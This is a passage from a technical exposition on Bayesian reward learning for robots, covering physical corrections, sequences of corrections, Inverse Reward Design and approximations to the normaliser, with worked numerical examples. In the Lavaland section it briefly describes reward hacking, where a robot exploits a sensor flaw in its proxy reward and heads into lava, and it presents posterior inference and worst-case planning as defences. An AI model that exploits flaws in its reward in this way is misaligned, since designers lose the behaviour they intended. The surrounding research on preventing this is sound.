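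Bobu and colleagues turn this into a noisily rational model of the torque, given the features it produced:

P(u_h | β, Φ(ξ_h)) = exp(−β‖u_h‖²) / ∫ exp(−β[‖ũ‖² + M‖Φ(ξ̃) − Φ(ξ_h)‖²]) dũ.

Here ξ̃ is the trajectory that an alternative torque ũ would produce, and the large number M practically excludes torques that lead to other feature counts. The exponent peaks near u*, where the M term vanishes. A Laplace approximation there gives

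log P ≈ −β(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant,

where k is the number of torque dimensions, seven for this arm. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / [2(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

The (k/2) log β term comes from the determinant in the Laplace approximation. The derivation of the additive update discards this determinant, but if we discarded it here, the likelihood could only fall as β rises, and the estimate of β would be zero for every imperfect push.

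Suppose a planar robot has k = 2 and its only feature is height. A push of 4 units down and 1 unit sideways has a squared size of 17. The efficient version, 4 units straight down, has a squared size of 16, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 1) = 1. A push of 1 unit down and 4 units sideways also has a squared size of 17, but its efficient version has a squared size of 1, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 16) = 0.0625. Both pushes take the same total effort, but the estimated rationality β̂ is sixteen times lower for the second because most of that push is sideways.

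However, the formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms. If the person makes the sideways push a quarter as hard, with 0.25 units down and 1 unit sideways, β̂ rises to 1. A gentle irrelevant push can therefore look as relevant as a firm, well-aimed one.

β̂ also has no upper limit, and a perfectly efficient push makes it infinite. Bobu and colleagues convert it into a probability by using data from pushes whose purpose they knew. Let r = 1 mean that the correction concerns a feature the robot has, and r = 0 that it does not. They fit a chi-squared distribution to the values of β̂ in each group and treat both groups as equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the relevance probability p = P(r = 1 | β̂). Because people often change several features by accident, the researchers compute β̂ separately for each feature.

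### The relevance-weighted update

The second step updates θ with a likelihood that has one part for each value of r. Bobu and colleagues minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, so the signs are reversed. In cost form, a weight goes up when the person reduces the corresponding feature count. The two parts are

P(Φ(ξ_h) | θ, r = 1) ≈ exp(−θ·ΔΦ),

P(Φ(ξ_h) | θ, r = 0) = (ν/π)^(m/2) exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²).

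The relevant part is the approximate likelihood behind the additive update. The irrelevant part does not contain θ and treats the feature change as Gaussian noise around the robot's plan, where m is the number of features and ν is the noise precision. Write q for the value of this noise density. With a Gaussian prior centred on the current estimate, the posterior is proportional to

exp(−‖θ − θ̂‖²/2α) × [p exp(−θ·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)q].

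The logarithm of this sum does not separate as it did for the additive update. Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α w(θ̂′) ΔΦ, where w(θ) = p exp(−θ·ΔΦ) / [p exp(−θ·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)q].

If p = 1, then w = 1 and the rule reduces to the additive update. If p = 0, the weights do not change. For any value in between, the new weights θ̂′ appear on both sides of the equation, so the robot has to solve for them numerically.

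Suppose there is one feature, with θ̂ = 0, α = 1, ΔΦ = −0.5 and ν = 1. The noise density q is then 0.439. With p = 0.5, substituting θ = 0 into the right-hand side gives 0.347. Substituting that value gives 0.365, and the next iteration gives 0.366, where the estimate settles. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a correction four times as large.

| Relevance probability p | New weight if ΔΦ = −0.5 | New weight if ΔΦ = −2 |
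|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 2.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.997 |

For the small correction, a relevance of 0.5 produces 73% of the full update, and a relevance of 0.1 produces 21%. These updates are larger than p alone would suggest because the two parts of the likelihood are on different scales. The approximation to the normaliser dropped constant factors, which is harmless when every term shares them, but here the robot compares the result with a noise density that kept its constant.

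The large correction receives almost the whole update even when the robot considers it 90% likely to be irrelevant. Gaussian noise with precision 1 is very unlikely to produce a feature change of 2, and this outweighs the evidence from β̂. Designers therefore need to match ν to the typical size of corrections. Bobu and colleagues point out in the extension that the rule reverts to the full update if ν is very small or very large, and they could not yet set ν automatically.

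A large correction can also give the equation more than one solution, but only if α‖ΔΦ‖² is greater than 4. When it does, one solution lies near the old weights and another near the full update, with a low point of the posterior between them. A numerical solver that starts from the old weights may stop at the nearer solution even if the posterior is higher at the other.

### Tests with missing features

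To collect the calibration data, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to correct a moving JACO arm once per run. Participants changed the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or the angle of a cup. The robot did not learn during these runs. They later calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included only some of the features, so the same push could count as relevant in one analysis and irrelevant in another.

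Relevant pushes had a significantly higher β̂ than irrelevant ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Most irrelevant pushes had values near zero, but they still caused non-negligible changes in the features the robot knew, so the additive update would have learned the wrong thing from them. The 521 degrees of freedom come from only twelve people, so the p-value probably overstates the precision.

Twelve people then took part in a user study in which the robot learned while it moved. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When it lacked the feature, participants also had to correct any unwanted changes the robot made in response to their pushes.

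With the feature missing, the relevance-weighted robot had lower regret than the additive robot (p = 0.001). With the feature present, their regret did not differ (p = 0.9991), so caution did no measurable harm. The 2020 extension reports the same user study in more detail, so it is not a replication. It adds that the weights travelled a shorter distance during learning when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025), which suggests less learning and unlearning.

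Participants also reported less unintended learning. The papers give F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046 for this result, although that F-value with seven degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. One of the figures is probably a misprint, but the difference is significant at the 5% level either way.

The study is good evidence that a robot can avoid learning some wrong things from corrections. But Bobu and colleagues calibrated and tested the relevance estimate on the same kinds of corrections and the same model of arm. Calibrating it for a new feature or a different arm would require new labelled pushes. Even a perfect relevance estimate would not identify what the person wanted.

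### Finding out what the person meant

In the 2020 extension, Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when β is low under every θ. Several methods get the missing information by changing what the person provides. In one that Ngui and colleagues describe, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, people teach the robot a new feature through short movements from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach a robot about a laptop, for example, they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away. The robot can then add the new feature to Φ and return to learning weights. Ngui and colleagues based their experiment with the moved laptop on this method.

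Sometimes the feature already exists but the data provide little information about its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes a test for this in demonstrations. If people consistently optimise a feature, its value should vary little between demonstrations, so wide variation suggests they have not specified it well. The robot describes the gap in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations that address it. It recovered the reward better with these targeted requests than with random ones. Low variation is an imperfect signal, though, because a feature may also stay constant when the room leaves people no other way to move.

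*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct the imperfect posterior from the first round of teaching. It then uses the corrected posterior as the prior for the next round and directs preference questions at the poorly specified features. The additive update has no comparable mechanism because its Gaussian prior gives every weight the same variance α. If each weight had its own variance α_i, the update would become θ̂_i ← θ̂_i + α_iΔΦ_i, and the robot could learn faster about features that earlier teaching had left uncertain. However, a large α_i would also amplify accidental changes, because separate variances would not identify which changes in a push were intentional.

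### Corrections that make sense only together

Even an intentional correction to a known feature can mislead the robot if the person plans to follow it with another. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues describe two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards the wrong part of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push moves that arm in the right direction but squeezes or stretches the bag. Pushing the other arm then restores the bag's shape. A robot that treats the pushes as independent takes the first one as evidence that the bag's shape does not matter.

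Li and colleagues instead assign one score to the whole sequence. They deform the original plan with the first push to obtain ξ¹, deform ξ¹ with the second push to obtain ξ², and so on up to push K. The score, which they call the accumulated evidence, is

D(θ) = Σ_i δ^(K−i) θ·Φ(ξ^i) − λ Σ_i ‖u_i‖²,

where u_i is the torque of push i and δ reduces the weight of earlier trajectories. The sum rewards good intermediate trajectories as well as a good final one, since people will not normally crush the groceries in order to finish sooner. The effort term counts against weights under which some of the pushes were unnecessary.

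The likelihood is proportional to exp(D(θ)). Li and colleagues replace its normaliser with exp(D*(θ)), where D*(θ) is the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could achieve under θ. They find D*(θ) by sampling times for the pushes at random and optimising the forces for each set of times. This is slow, but D* depends only on the initial plan, θ, K and the model's settings, so they can compute it in advance for a list of candidate weights and look up the values during the task.

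Suppose the two features are progress towards the goal and the shape of the bag, with a shape value of 0 for an undistorted bag and negative values for a distorted one. The original plan has feature counts of (0, 0). One push on the left arm changes them to (1, −1), and a push on the right arm then changes them to (2, 0). A careful person has weights (1, 1), a careless person has weights (1, 0), and the robot's prior gives them equal probability. The example leaves out effort and uses δ = 1.

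Suppose an independent model compares each result with the best trajectory, which has counts of (2, 0) for both people. The result of the first push falls short of the best trajectory by 2 under the careful weights and by 1 under the careless ones. The second push reaches the best trajectory under both, so it provides nothing to offset the evidence from the first. The robot ends up 73% confident that the person is careless.

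The sequence model gives D = 0 + 2 = 2 under the careful weights and D = 1 + 2 = 3 under the careless ones. In both cases this is the highest score that two single-arm pushes can get, so the belief stays at 50%. This removes the false evidence, but the robot has not learned that the person is careful. Summing over all four ways of pushing the two arms, instead of using only the best one, gives the observed sequence a probability of 0.44 under the careful weights and 0.25 under the careless ones. The belief that the person is careful then rises to 64%, because a careless person would have been just as likely to push the same arm twice.

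The score does not reduce well to an additive rule. Under the current estimate, the robot's own plan is already best, so the highest-scoring sequence contains no pushes at all. One gradient step would then give

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α Σ_i δ^(K−i) [Φ(ξ^i) − Φ(ξ_r)].

In the bag example, the sum is (1, −1) + (2, 0) = (3, −1), which still lowers the weight on the shape of the bag. The sequence model avoids this error by calculating what the person could have achieved under each candidate θ, which a single step from θ̂ does not do. Li and colleagues therefore choose among a finite set of weights. A robot with continuous weights would need many more precomputed values and would have to recompute them for every new starting plan.

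The model was tested with nine people and two Franka Emika Panda arms carrying a grocery bag. Each participant provided five sequences of corrections, and the robot chose among three possible sets of weights. The comparison included an independent model and another that used only the initial and final trajectories.

| Model | Correct choice of weights |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82.22% |
| Final trajectory only | 53.33% |
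| Independent corrections | 31.11% |

The independent model did no better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The probability it assigned to the correct weights sometimes started high and then fell as more pushes arrived. In a browser-based navigation task with 15 participants, the sequence model also performed best when two robots had to keep formation. But with a single robot, using only the final trajectory was about as accurate, because people could correct the path almost completely. The sequence model's large advantage with the grocery bag therefore applies to tasks in which no single push can express what the person wants.

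## Deriving a posterior when the feedback is a written reward function

Designers who write a reward function by hand usually choose its weights by trying some values, watching the robot in a few test settings, and adjusting the weights until the behaviour looks right. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the finished function as evidence about what the designer wants, much like a push or a demonstration, even though it specifies every weight. They call it a proxy reward and argue that a robot should interpret it in light of the settings in which the designer tested it.

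In the main example, an engineer, Alice, programs a mobile robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, and her reward function penalises grass. The robot later comes across lava, which the function does not penalise, and drives straight through it. Alice's tests contained no lava, so a function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in all of them. The missing penalty therefore does not show that she doesn't mind lava.

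### The proxy as a noisy choice

Let θ̃ stand for the weights of the proxy and θ, as before, for the weights the designer really has in mind. Let Φ̃ be the average feature counts that the robot produces in the training environment when it plans with θ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the resulting behaviour earns more true reward in training:

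P(θ̃ | θ) = exp(β θ·Φ̃) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ·Φ̃′) dθ̃′.

The integral runs over every proxy θ̃′ that the designer could have written, and Φ̃′ is the behaviour that θ̃′ would have produced. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(θ | θ̃) ∝ exp(β θ·Φ̃) P(θ) / Z(θ).

This has the same form as the noisily rational model of a trajectory, except that the person now chooses among reward functions. The rationality β describes how good the designer is at picking a proxy. The numbers in θ̃ matter only through the behaviour they cause, so a designer who writes −3 for grass and one who writes −30 provide the same evidence if the robot takes the same route in both cases. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a noisily rational robot, which makes Φ̃ an average over many routes. The examples below use a robot that always takes its best route.)

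They compare this kind of inference to the way people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The listener considers what else the speaker could have said, just as Z(θ) accounts for the proxies that the designer could have written.

The normaliser is hard to compute because the robot has to solve a planning problem to find Φ̃′ for each alternative proxy. With 50 weights and ten possible values for each, this means 10⁵⁰ planning problems. The task is easier than it was for corrections in one respect, because the route a proxy leads to does not depend on θ. The robot can therefore plan once per proxy and reuse the result for every θ it considers.

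### An example with three candidate weights

Suppose the features count the dirt, grass and lava cells on a route. The training environment has a dirt route with counts (6, 0, 0) and a grass route with counts (2, 2, 0). The designer writes the proxy weights (−1, −3, 0), and the robot takes the dirt route. The robot's prior gives equal probability to three candidates for the true weights. The first matches the proxy, which gives lava a weight of 0. The second adds a lava penalty of 4, and the third has a smaller penalty for grass.

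The robot also needs the set of possible proxies to compute Z(θ). Suppose the designer always sets dirt to −1 and could have given grass any weight from −4 to 0. The robot takes the dirt route if the grass weight is below −2, so half of the possible proxies lead to each route. With β = 1, a designer with lava-neutral weights writes a proxy that leads to the dirt route with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.881.

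| Candidate weights | Reward of dirt route | Reward of grass route | Probability of a dirt-route proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava-neutral (−1, −3, 0) | −6 | −8 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| Lava-averse (−1, −3, −4) | −6 | −8 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| Grass-tolerant (−1, −1, 0) | −6 | −4 | 0.119 | 0.063 |

The proxy is strong evidence against the grass-tolerant weights, but it does not distinguish the lava-neutral weights from the lava-averse ones at any value of β, because neither training route crosses lava.

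Without the normaliser, the robot would learn nothing here, because all three candidates give the dirt route a reward of −6 and the posterior stays uniform. It would learn something false if both routes began with one unavoidable grass cell. The dirt route would then have a reward of −9 under the lava-neutral and lava-averse weights and −7 under the grass-tolerant ones, so the unnormalised posterior would put 79% on the grass-tolerant weights. The normalised posterior wouldn't change, because the extra cell multiplies the numerator and Z(θ) by the same factor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any constant vector added to the features.

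The set of possible proxies also affects the posterior. If the designer could have written any grass weight from −20 to 0, nine tenths of the proxies would lead to the dirt route. A designer who picked weights at random would probably have ended up with that route anyway, so the choice is weaker evidence against the grass-tolerant weights, and their probability rises from 0.063 to 0.218. Freedman and colleagues' warning about assuming the wrong alternatives therefore applies to written rewards too, and designers rarely record the range of weights they were willing to consider.

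### Sampling the alternative proxies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two ways to approximate Z(θ). The more direct one draws N proxies at random, plans with each in the training environment, and adds up the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate θ itself as one of the proxies:

Ẑ(θ) = exp(β θ·Φ_θ) + Σ_i exp(β θ·Φ_i).

Φ_i contains the feature counts from planning with sampled proxy i, and Φ_θ contains those from planning with θ.

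The extra term protects against unlucky samples. Suppose the robot draws only two proxies and both lead to the dirt route. The sum over samples is then 2e⁻⁶ for every candidate, and the posterior stays uniform. Adding each candidate's own best route includes the grass route for the grass-tolerant weights, and their probability falls to 0.138. The exact value is 0.063, so the extra term recovers most of the evidence. But the robot has to solve a new planning problem for every θ it evaluates, whereas the sampled proxies need planning only once.

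The formula above differs slightly from the paper's printed versions. In one version, the candidate's own term appears as θ·Φ_θ, outside any exponential. In the conference proceedings, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print it as exp(θ·Φ_θ), without β. The version without the exponential cannot be right because, with one sampled proxy for each route, it gives the lava-neutral weights a normaliser of −6 + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸, or about −5.997, and therefore a negative likelihood. Ignoring the sign and rescaling the results to add up to 1 would make the grass-tolerant weights the most probable, at 43%.

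The proceedings version gives sensible answers and agrees with the formula above at β = 1. For other values of β, adding a constant to the features changes the candidate's own term by a different factor from the rest of the sum, which changes the posterior. The posterior stays the same under such shifts only if the term has both the exponential and β. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) avoids the problem by averaging exp(β θ·Φ_i) over the sampled proxies, with no extra term. The missing exponential is almost certainly a misprint, and the missing β probably is too, but it is unclear from the two printed formulas which one the experiments used.

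### Pretending to have seen demonstrations

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies by a sum over trajectories. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use

Z(θ) ≈ [∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) dξ]^β.

The integral is the normaliser from maximum entropy learning. In a small grid world, dynamic programming can compute it without listing every path.

To see what this assumes, imagine that the designer had given a demonstration with feature counts Φ̃ instead of writing a function. With rationality 1, its likelihood is exp(θ·Φ̃) / ∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) dξ. If the designer had given β such demonstrations independently, their joint likelihood would be this fraction raised to the power β, which is

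exp(β θ·Φ̃) / [∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) dξ]^β.

This is the proxy's likelihood with the approximate normaliser. The robot therefore plans with the proxy in the training environment, treats the result as β demonstrations by the designer, and runs ordinary inference from demonstrations. β is larger for a more skilled designer.

In the three-weight example, this gives the same posterior as before, because β is 1 and there is one trajectory for each half of the proxies. The two models give different posteriors when β is large. For example, the dirt route leads by 2 under the lava-neutral weights (−1, −3, 0) and by 1 under (−1, −2.5, 0). If β = 10, a designer with either set of weights would almost certainly write a proxy that leads to the dirt route, so the proxy hardly favours one over the other. The approximation instead treats the proxy as ten demonstrations by a person with rationality 1, who would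 sometimes take the grass route, and more often if the difference were small. Ten dirt routes in a row make the stronger preference about 6.4 times as likely as the weaker one, so using the approximation means inferring strong preferences from a designer's skill.

It also includes trajectories that no proxy would produce. A compromise route with counts (4, 1.1, 0) is never the best of the three for a proxy that penalises both dirt and grass, so it contributes to the integral over trajectories but not to the integral over those proxies.

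The maximum entropy version is closely related to the additive update. The gradient of its log-likelihood is β times the difference between Φ̃ and the average feature counts that the model predicts for θ. If the robot is noisily rational, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, this difference is exactly zero at θ = θ̃, so the proxy maximises the likelihood. With a uniform prior, the proxy is then a MAP estimate, and a robot that keeps only the MAP estimate may follow the proxy literally. The lava-averse weights fit equally well, but a point estimate doesn't include that information. Replacing the posterior with a single value was convenient for corrections and lost some accuracy, but for a written reward it can discard everything the inference was meant to provide.

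### Planning for the worst sample

Suppose the robot from the example must now choose between a lava shortcut with counts (2, 0, 1) and a dirt detour with counts (5, 0, 0).

| Method of planning | Lava shortcut | Dirt detour | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal proxy (−1, −3, 0) | −2 | −5 | Shortcut |
| Posterior mean (−1, −2.87, −1.87) | −3.87 | −5 | Shortcut |
| Worst of the three candidates | −6 | −5 | Detour |

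The posterior mean penalizes lava, but not enough to justify crossing three extra cells of dirt. The detour would have a higher expected reward only if the lava-averse weights had a probability above 0.75. If crossing lava is unacceptable, the robot needs either a different prior or a criterion other than expected reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues change the criterion. They draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest reward under any of them is highest:

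ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i θ_i·Φ(ξ).

The lava-averse weights give the shortcut −6, which is worse than the detour's −5, so the robot goes around.

This protection comes from the prior, since the proxy provided no information about lava. The probability of the lava penalty rose from 0.333 to 0.468 only because the prior paired tolerance of grass with indifference to lava. If the prior had also included (−1, −1, −4), that probability would have stayed at one half. If the prior had contained no lava-averse weights, the worst-case plan would have crossed the lava.

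The robot also becomes more cautious as it draws more samples, even though its beliefs stay the same. Suppose the prior on the lava weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training leaves it unchanged. The lowest of 10 samples is about −1.5 on average, the lowest of 100 about −2.5, and the lowest of 1,000 about −3.2. A designer who increases the number of samples to get a more accurate posterior therefore also changes how the robot behaves.

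The method avoids good surprises along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a robot would avoid if its tests had never included one. They expect that using the posterior to ask the designer further questions will work better. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves that a robot unsure whether an action is good gains by waiting for a person's answer if that person can veto the action and always does so correctly. In the lava example, the shortcut is better than the detour by 3 with probability 0.532 and worse by 1 with probability 0.468. A robot that planned with the mean would cross, so asking first would increase its reward by 0.468 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the reward by less than that, or about half a cell of dirt, assuming the designer answers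 without mistakes.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a grid world made up of dirt, grass, target and lava cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot followed the proxy literally. Others inferred a posterior, with either the sampled or the maximum entropy normaliser, and planned for the worst sample. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

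In two simple versions, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, and the researchers picked the proxies at random. One version tested for side effects by adding lava that the training map had lacked. The other tested for reward hacking, in which a robot exploits a flaw in its reward function. The robot had two sensors, each with its own three terrain features. Their readings always matched in training, so putting the weight on either sensor produced the same behaviour. At test time, the first sensor read lava as the target, while the second read it as grass. A robot whose proxy relied on the first sensor would head for the lava. Under the posterior, the weight was just as likely to belong on the second sensor, so the cautious robot went to the cell that both sensors identified as the target.

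In two harder versions, the robot had no lava feature. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, the proxy came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, a classifier labelled each cell as one of those three, and the proxy assigned the designer's intended reward for that label.

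Inferring the posterior reduced the number of runs that entered lava in the simple versions, for both side effects and reward hacking. The results were similar with the regression proxy, which is more impressive because the robot had no concept of lava. Training constrains θ mainly in the directions that distinguish dirt, grass and target from one another. Lava cells also differ from all three in other directions, where the posterior is still wide, so at least one posterior sample is likely to give them a low reward.

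The classifier made the problem much harder for every method. It had to give each lava cell one of the familiar labels, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target. Inference was also harder because the proxy produced its behaviour on the classified map, while the robot had to explain that behaviour with a linear reward on the 50 raw numbers before it could tell where the reward was uncertain.

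These experiments show that the posterior can be wide where it should be. They are weaker evidence that the whole system would be useful, because a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly on the only measure. The researchers also simulated the designer and assumed that errors in the proxy are independent, with no systematic mistakes. They note that the prior must include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no linear reward would be close enough.

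### Sensitivity to the planner and the reference point

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several worst-case planners on the two simple versions of Lavaland. One question was whether to pick the worst weights once for the whole trajectory or separately at each time step. The separate choice gives

ξ* = argmax_ξ Σ_t min_i θ_i·φ(s_t),

where φ(s_t) is the feature vector of the state at time t. This is more cautious, because different steps can use different weights, and it was substantially more robust in the comparison.

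They suggest that the samples are the reason. Suppose dirt has a weight of −1, lava and ice each have a true weight of −4, and the robot has drawn two samples, one penalising only lava and the other only ice. If a single sample must apply to the whole route, a route with one cell each of dirt, lava and ice has a worst reward of −5. The robot therefore prefers it to a safe route with seven cells of dirt, which has a reward of −7, although the hazardous route's true reward is −9. Choosing the worst sample at each step gives the correct −9, because each hazard needs only one sample that penalises it. With many types of terrain, a single sample that assigns low weights to all of them becomes very unlikely.

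They also had to choose a reference point, because adding a constant to all features can change which trajectory has the best worst case, even though it does not change which has the highest expected reward. One remedy is to subtract the reward of some reference behaviour under each sample before taking the minimum. The candidates were the initial state, the feature counts that the proxy produced in training, and the logarithm of the maximum entropy normaliser. In the lava example, the choice of reference can reverse the decision.

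| Reference | Worst score, lava shortcut | Worst score, dirt detour | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −5 | Detour |
| Training route (6, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | Detour |
| The lava shortcut itself | 0 | −3 | Shortcut |
| Log-normaliser over the two test routes | −1.31 | −3.05 | Shortcut |

If the shortcut is the reference, it scores zero under every sample, so the detour wins only if it is better under all three. Subtracting the log-normaliser also makes the robot take the shortcut, but for a more defensible reason. The log-normaliser is close to the best reward available under each sample, so subtracting it gives roughly the regret, which is at most 1 for the shortcut but may be 3 for the detour. If the lava penalty were 40 instead of 4, subtracting the log-normaliser would make the robot take the detour, but using the shortcut as the reference would still send it through the lava.

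In Lavaland, the training feature counts worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the test maps being so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually find a route like those it had taken in training. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation. They selected the planner for the main experiment using two of that experiment's four versions, so the results probably show the method at its best.

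### Smaller sets of proxies

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) makes the normaliser easier to compute by asking the designer which reward function on a short list works best in the training environment, rather than asking for one proxy out of all possible ones. Z(θ) is then a sum with one term for each function on the list. The robot plans with a pool of proxies in advance and stores the trajectories, so it does no planning while it chooses questions or updates its beliefs.

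Short lists can also reveal more than the full set, from which a perfectly rational designer only identifies the proxy with the best behaviour. If a list contains two mediocre proxies, the designer's choice shows which kind of mediocre behaviour they prefer. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with a flight-booking program. Its training flights include a cheap direct daytime flight, so the designer never has to think about overnight flights and forgets to penalise them. The program can learn the designer's preference about overnight flights by offering the designer two reward functions that both lead to worse choices, one of them an overnight flight.

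They tested the method on simulated designers, with 20 questions per experiment. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was to navigate a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. Most experiments used a million candidate weight vectors, so they could compute the posterior over this set exactly. After as few as five questions, planning with the posterior mean led to lower regret in new environments when the questions used short lists, even randomly chosen ones, than when they used the full set. On the first question, longer lists did better. Choosing each list to maximise the expected information about θ improved the results further.

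A narrow posterior can be misleading. In one of their tests, the true reward contained products of pairs of features, but the robot assumed that it was linear. The posterior became narrow, normally a sign that the robot has learned a lot, but regret in new environments stayed high. When the robot allowed for quadratic rewards, it could learn them even from questions about linear proxies, because the likelihood depends on a proxy only through the behaviour it produces.

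The simulated designers answered according to the model that the robot assumed, with the same β of 0.5, so these results don't show how well people would answer. Mindermann and colleagues point out that no question can reveal the weight of a feature missing from the training environment, such as lava in Lavaland.

### One proxy for each environment

To learn how the designer values lava, we can have them consider an environment that contains it. Ratner and colleagues ask for a separate proxy in each of several environments. They assume the proxies are independent given θ, so the likelihoods multiply, each with its own normaliser.

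Suppose the designer in the three-weight example also sees the lava shortcut and the dirt detour, and writes a proxy that leads to the detour. If half of the possible proxies lead to the shortcut and half to the detour, the probability of this choice is 0.731 under the lava-averse weights and 0.047 under the other two. The lava-averse weights now have a posterior probability of 0.931, and the mean weight on lava falls to −3.73. A robot that plans with the posterior mean will take the detour, so it no longer needs worst-case planning to avoid the lava.

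Ratner and colleagues mainly wanted to make the designer's work easier. They recruited 30 people online to design rewards for five grid worlds and 60 to design them for a simulated seven-joint arm that moved near a person and a vase. Participants adjusted sliders to reproduce a path on the screen. They designed either one reward for all environments or a separate one for each.

Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average than joint design, and its posterior mean led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found it easier. Only the separate proxies had gone through Bayesian inference, so some of the difference in regret could have come from the inference. To check this, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the joint rewards. This lowered the joint rewards' regret in the grid worlds, but separate design still did significantly better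 in both studies.

Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five features, and made little difference when every environment contained all of them. Environments in which many different rewards produced the desired path were quicker to design for but led to higher regret afterwards. This fits the Bayesian account, because a proxy provides little evidence if most of the alternatives would have worked as well. Participants in all of these studies knew the path they had to produce, which real designers often have to work out for themselves.

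### Choosing the next environment

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes environments to the designer. It represents its posterior as a set of sampled reward weights and looks for the environment in which the designer's next proxy reward would reduce its uncertainty most. Each search requires planning with every sampled weight vector in every candidate environment, so 1,000 samples and 100 environments would mean 100,000 planning problems. He and Dragan could solve the planning problems in batches because their driving simulator was simple and differentiable.

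The task was to merge a car into the left lane among other vehicles and obstacles. In simulation, the proposed environments led to lower regret than random ones or ones that looked difficult because the obstacles were close. He and Dragan then had fourteen robotics experts from their institution design rewards for the car over four rounds. There was no true reward to compare with, so they counted violations such as collisions and driving off the track. The proposed environments led to the fewest violations. Some of these environments looked easy but exposed subtle faults, including near-collisions that none of the violation checks would have caught.

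Designers could either write a proxy for the new environment alone or revise one that had to work in all environments so far. In the second case, He and Dragan treat each revision as independent of the earlier ones and multiply the posterior by its likelihood for the whole set of environments. This counts the older environments again at every round. In the three-weight example, a designer who kept the same proxy for a second round would lower the probability of the grass-tolerant weights from 6.3% to 0.9% without providing new information. Writing a proxy for the new environment alone avoids this repeated counting.

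## Choosing and testing an approximation to the normaliser

The update rules in the previous sections replace the normaliser Z(θ) with quantities that are easier to compute. Hoegerman and Losey compare the main options. They sort earlier methods into three groups, which ignore the normaliser, estimate it from sampled trajectories, or replace it with the largest exponentiated reward. They add a fourth option from statistics, double Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which cancels the normaliser instead of estimating it.

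The choice matters more as evidence accumulates. If a person gives K independent demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_K, the posterior is

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξ_K) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ·Σ_i Φ(ξ_i)) / Z(θ)^K.

If an approximation gets the ratio of two normalisers wrong by 10%, the evidence will be off by 33% after three demonstrations and by a factor of 6.7 after twenty.

### Ignoring the normaliser

Setting Z(θ) to 1 does no harm if the true normaliser is the same for every θ. Hoegerman and Losey also propose a test of this condition for linear rewards. They state that if θ is a unit vector, Z is constant if and only if the achievable feature counts form a sphere centred on zero.

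The proof supports neither direction. According to the proof, two weight vectors can have equal normalisers only if every reward achievable under one is also achievable under the other. A filled disc of feature counts meets this requirement as well as a circle does. If trajectories are spread evenly over the disc, rotating θ leaves Z unchanged, so the feature counts need not lie on a sphere.

Z(θ) is guaranteed to be constant at every β if the distribution of feature counts over trajectories is the same in every direction from zero. It is not enough for the counts to lie on a sphere, because Z(θ) sums over trajectories, and many trajectories can share the same counts. Suppose the counts lie on a circle of radius 1, and the density of trajectories varies as 1 + ½ cos of the angle, so that it is three times as high on one side as on the other. With β = 1, the normaliser is 1.57 times as large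 for weights that point towards the crowded side as for weights that point away from it. A robot that ignores Z will favour the crowded side by that factor.

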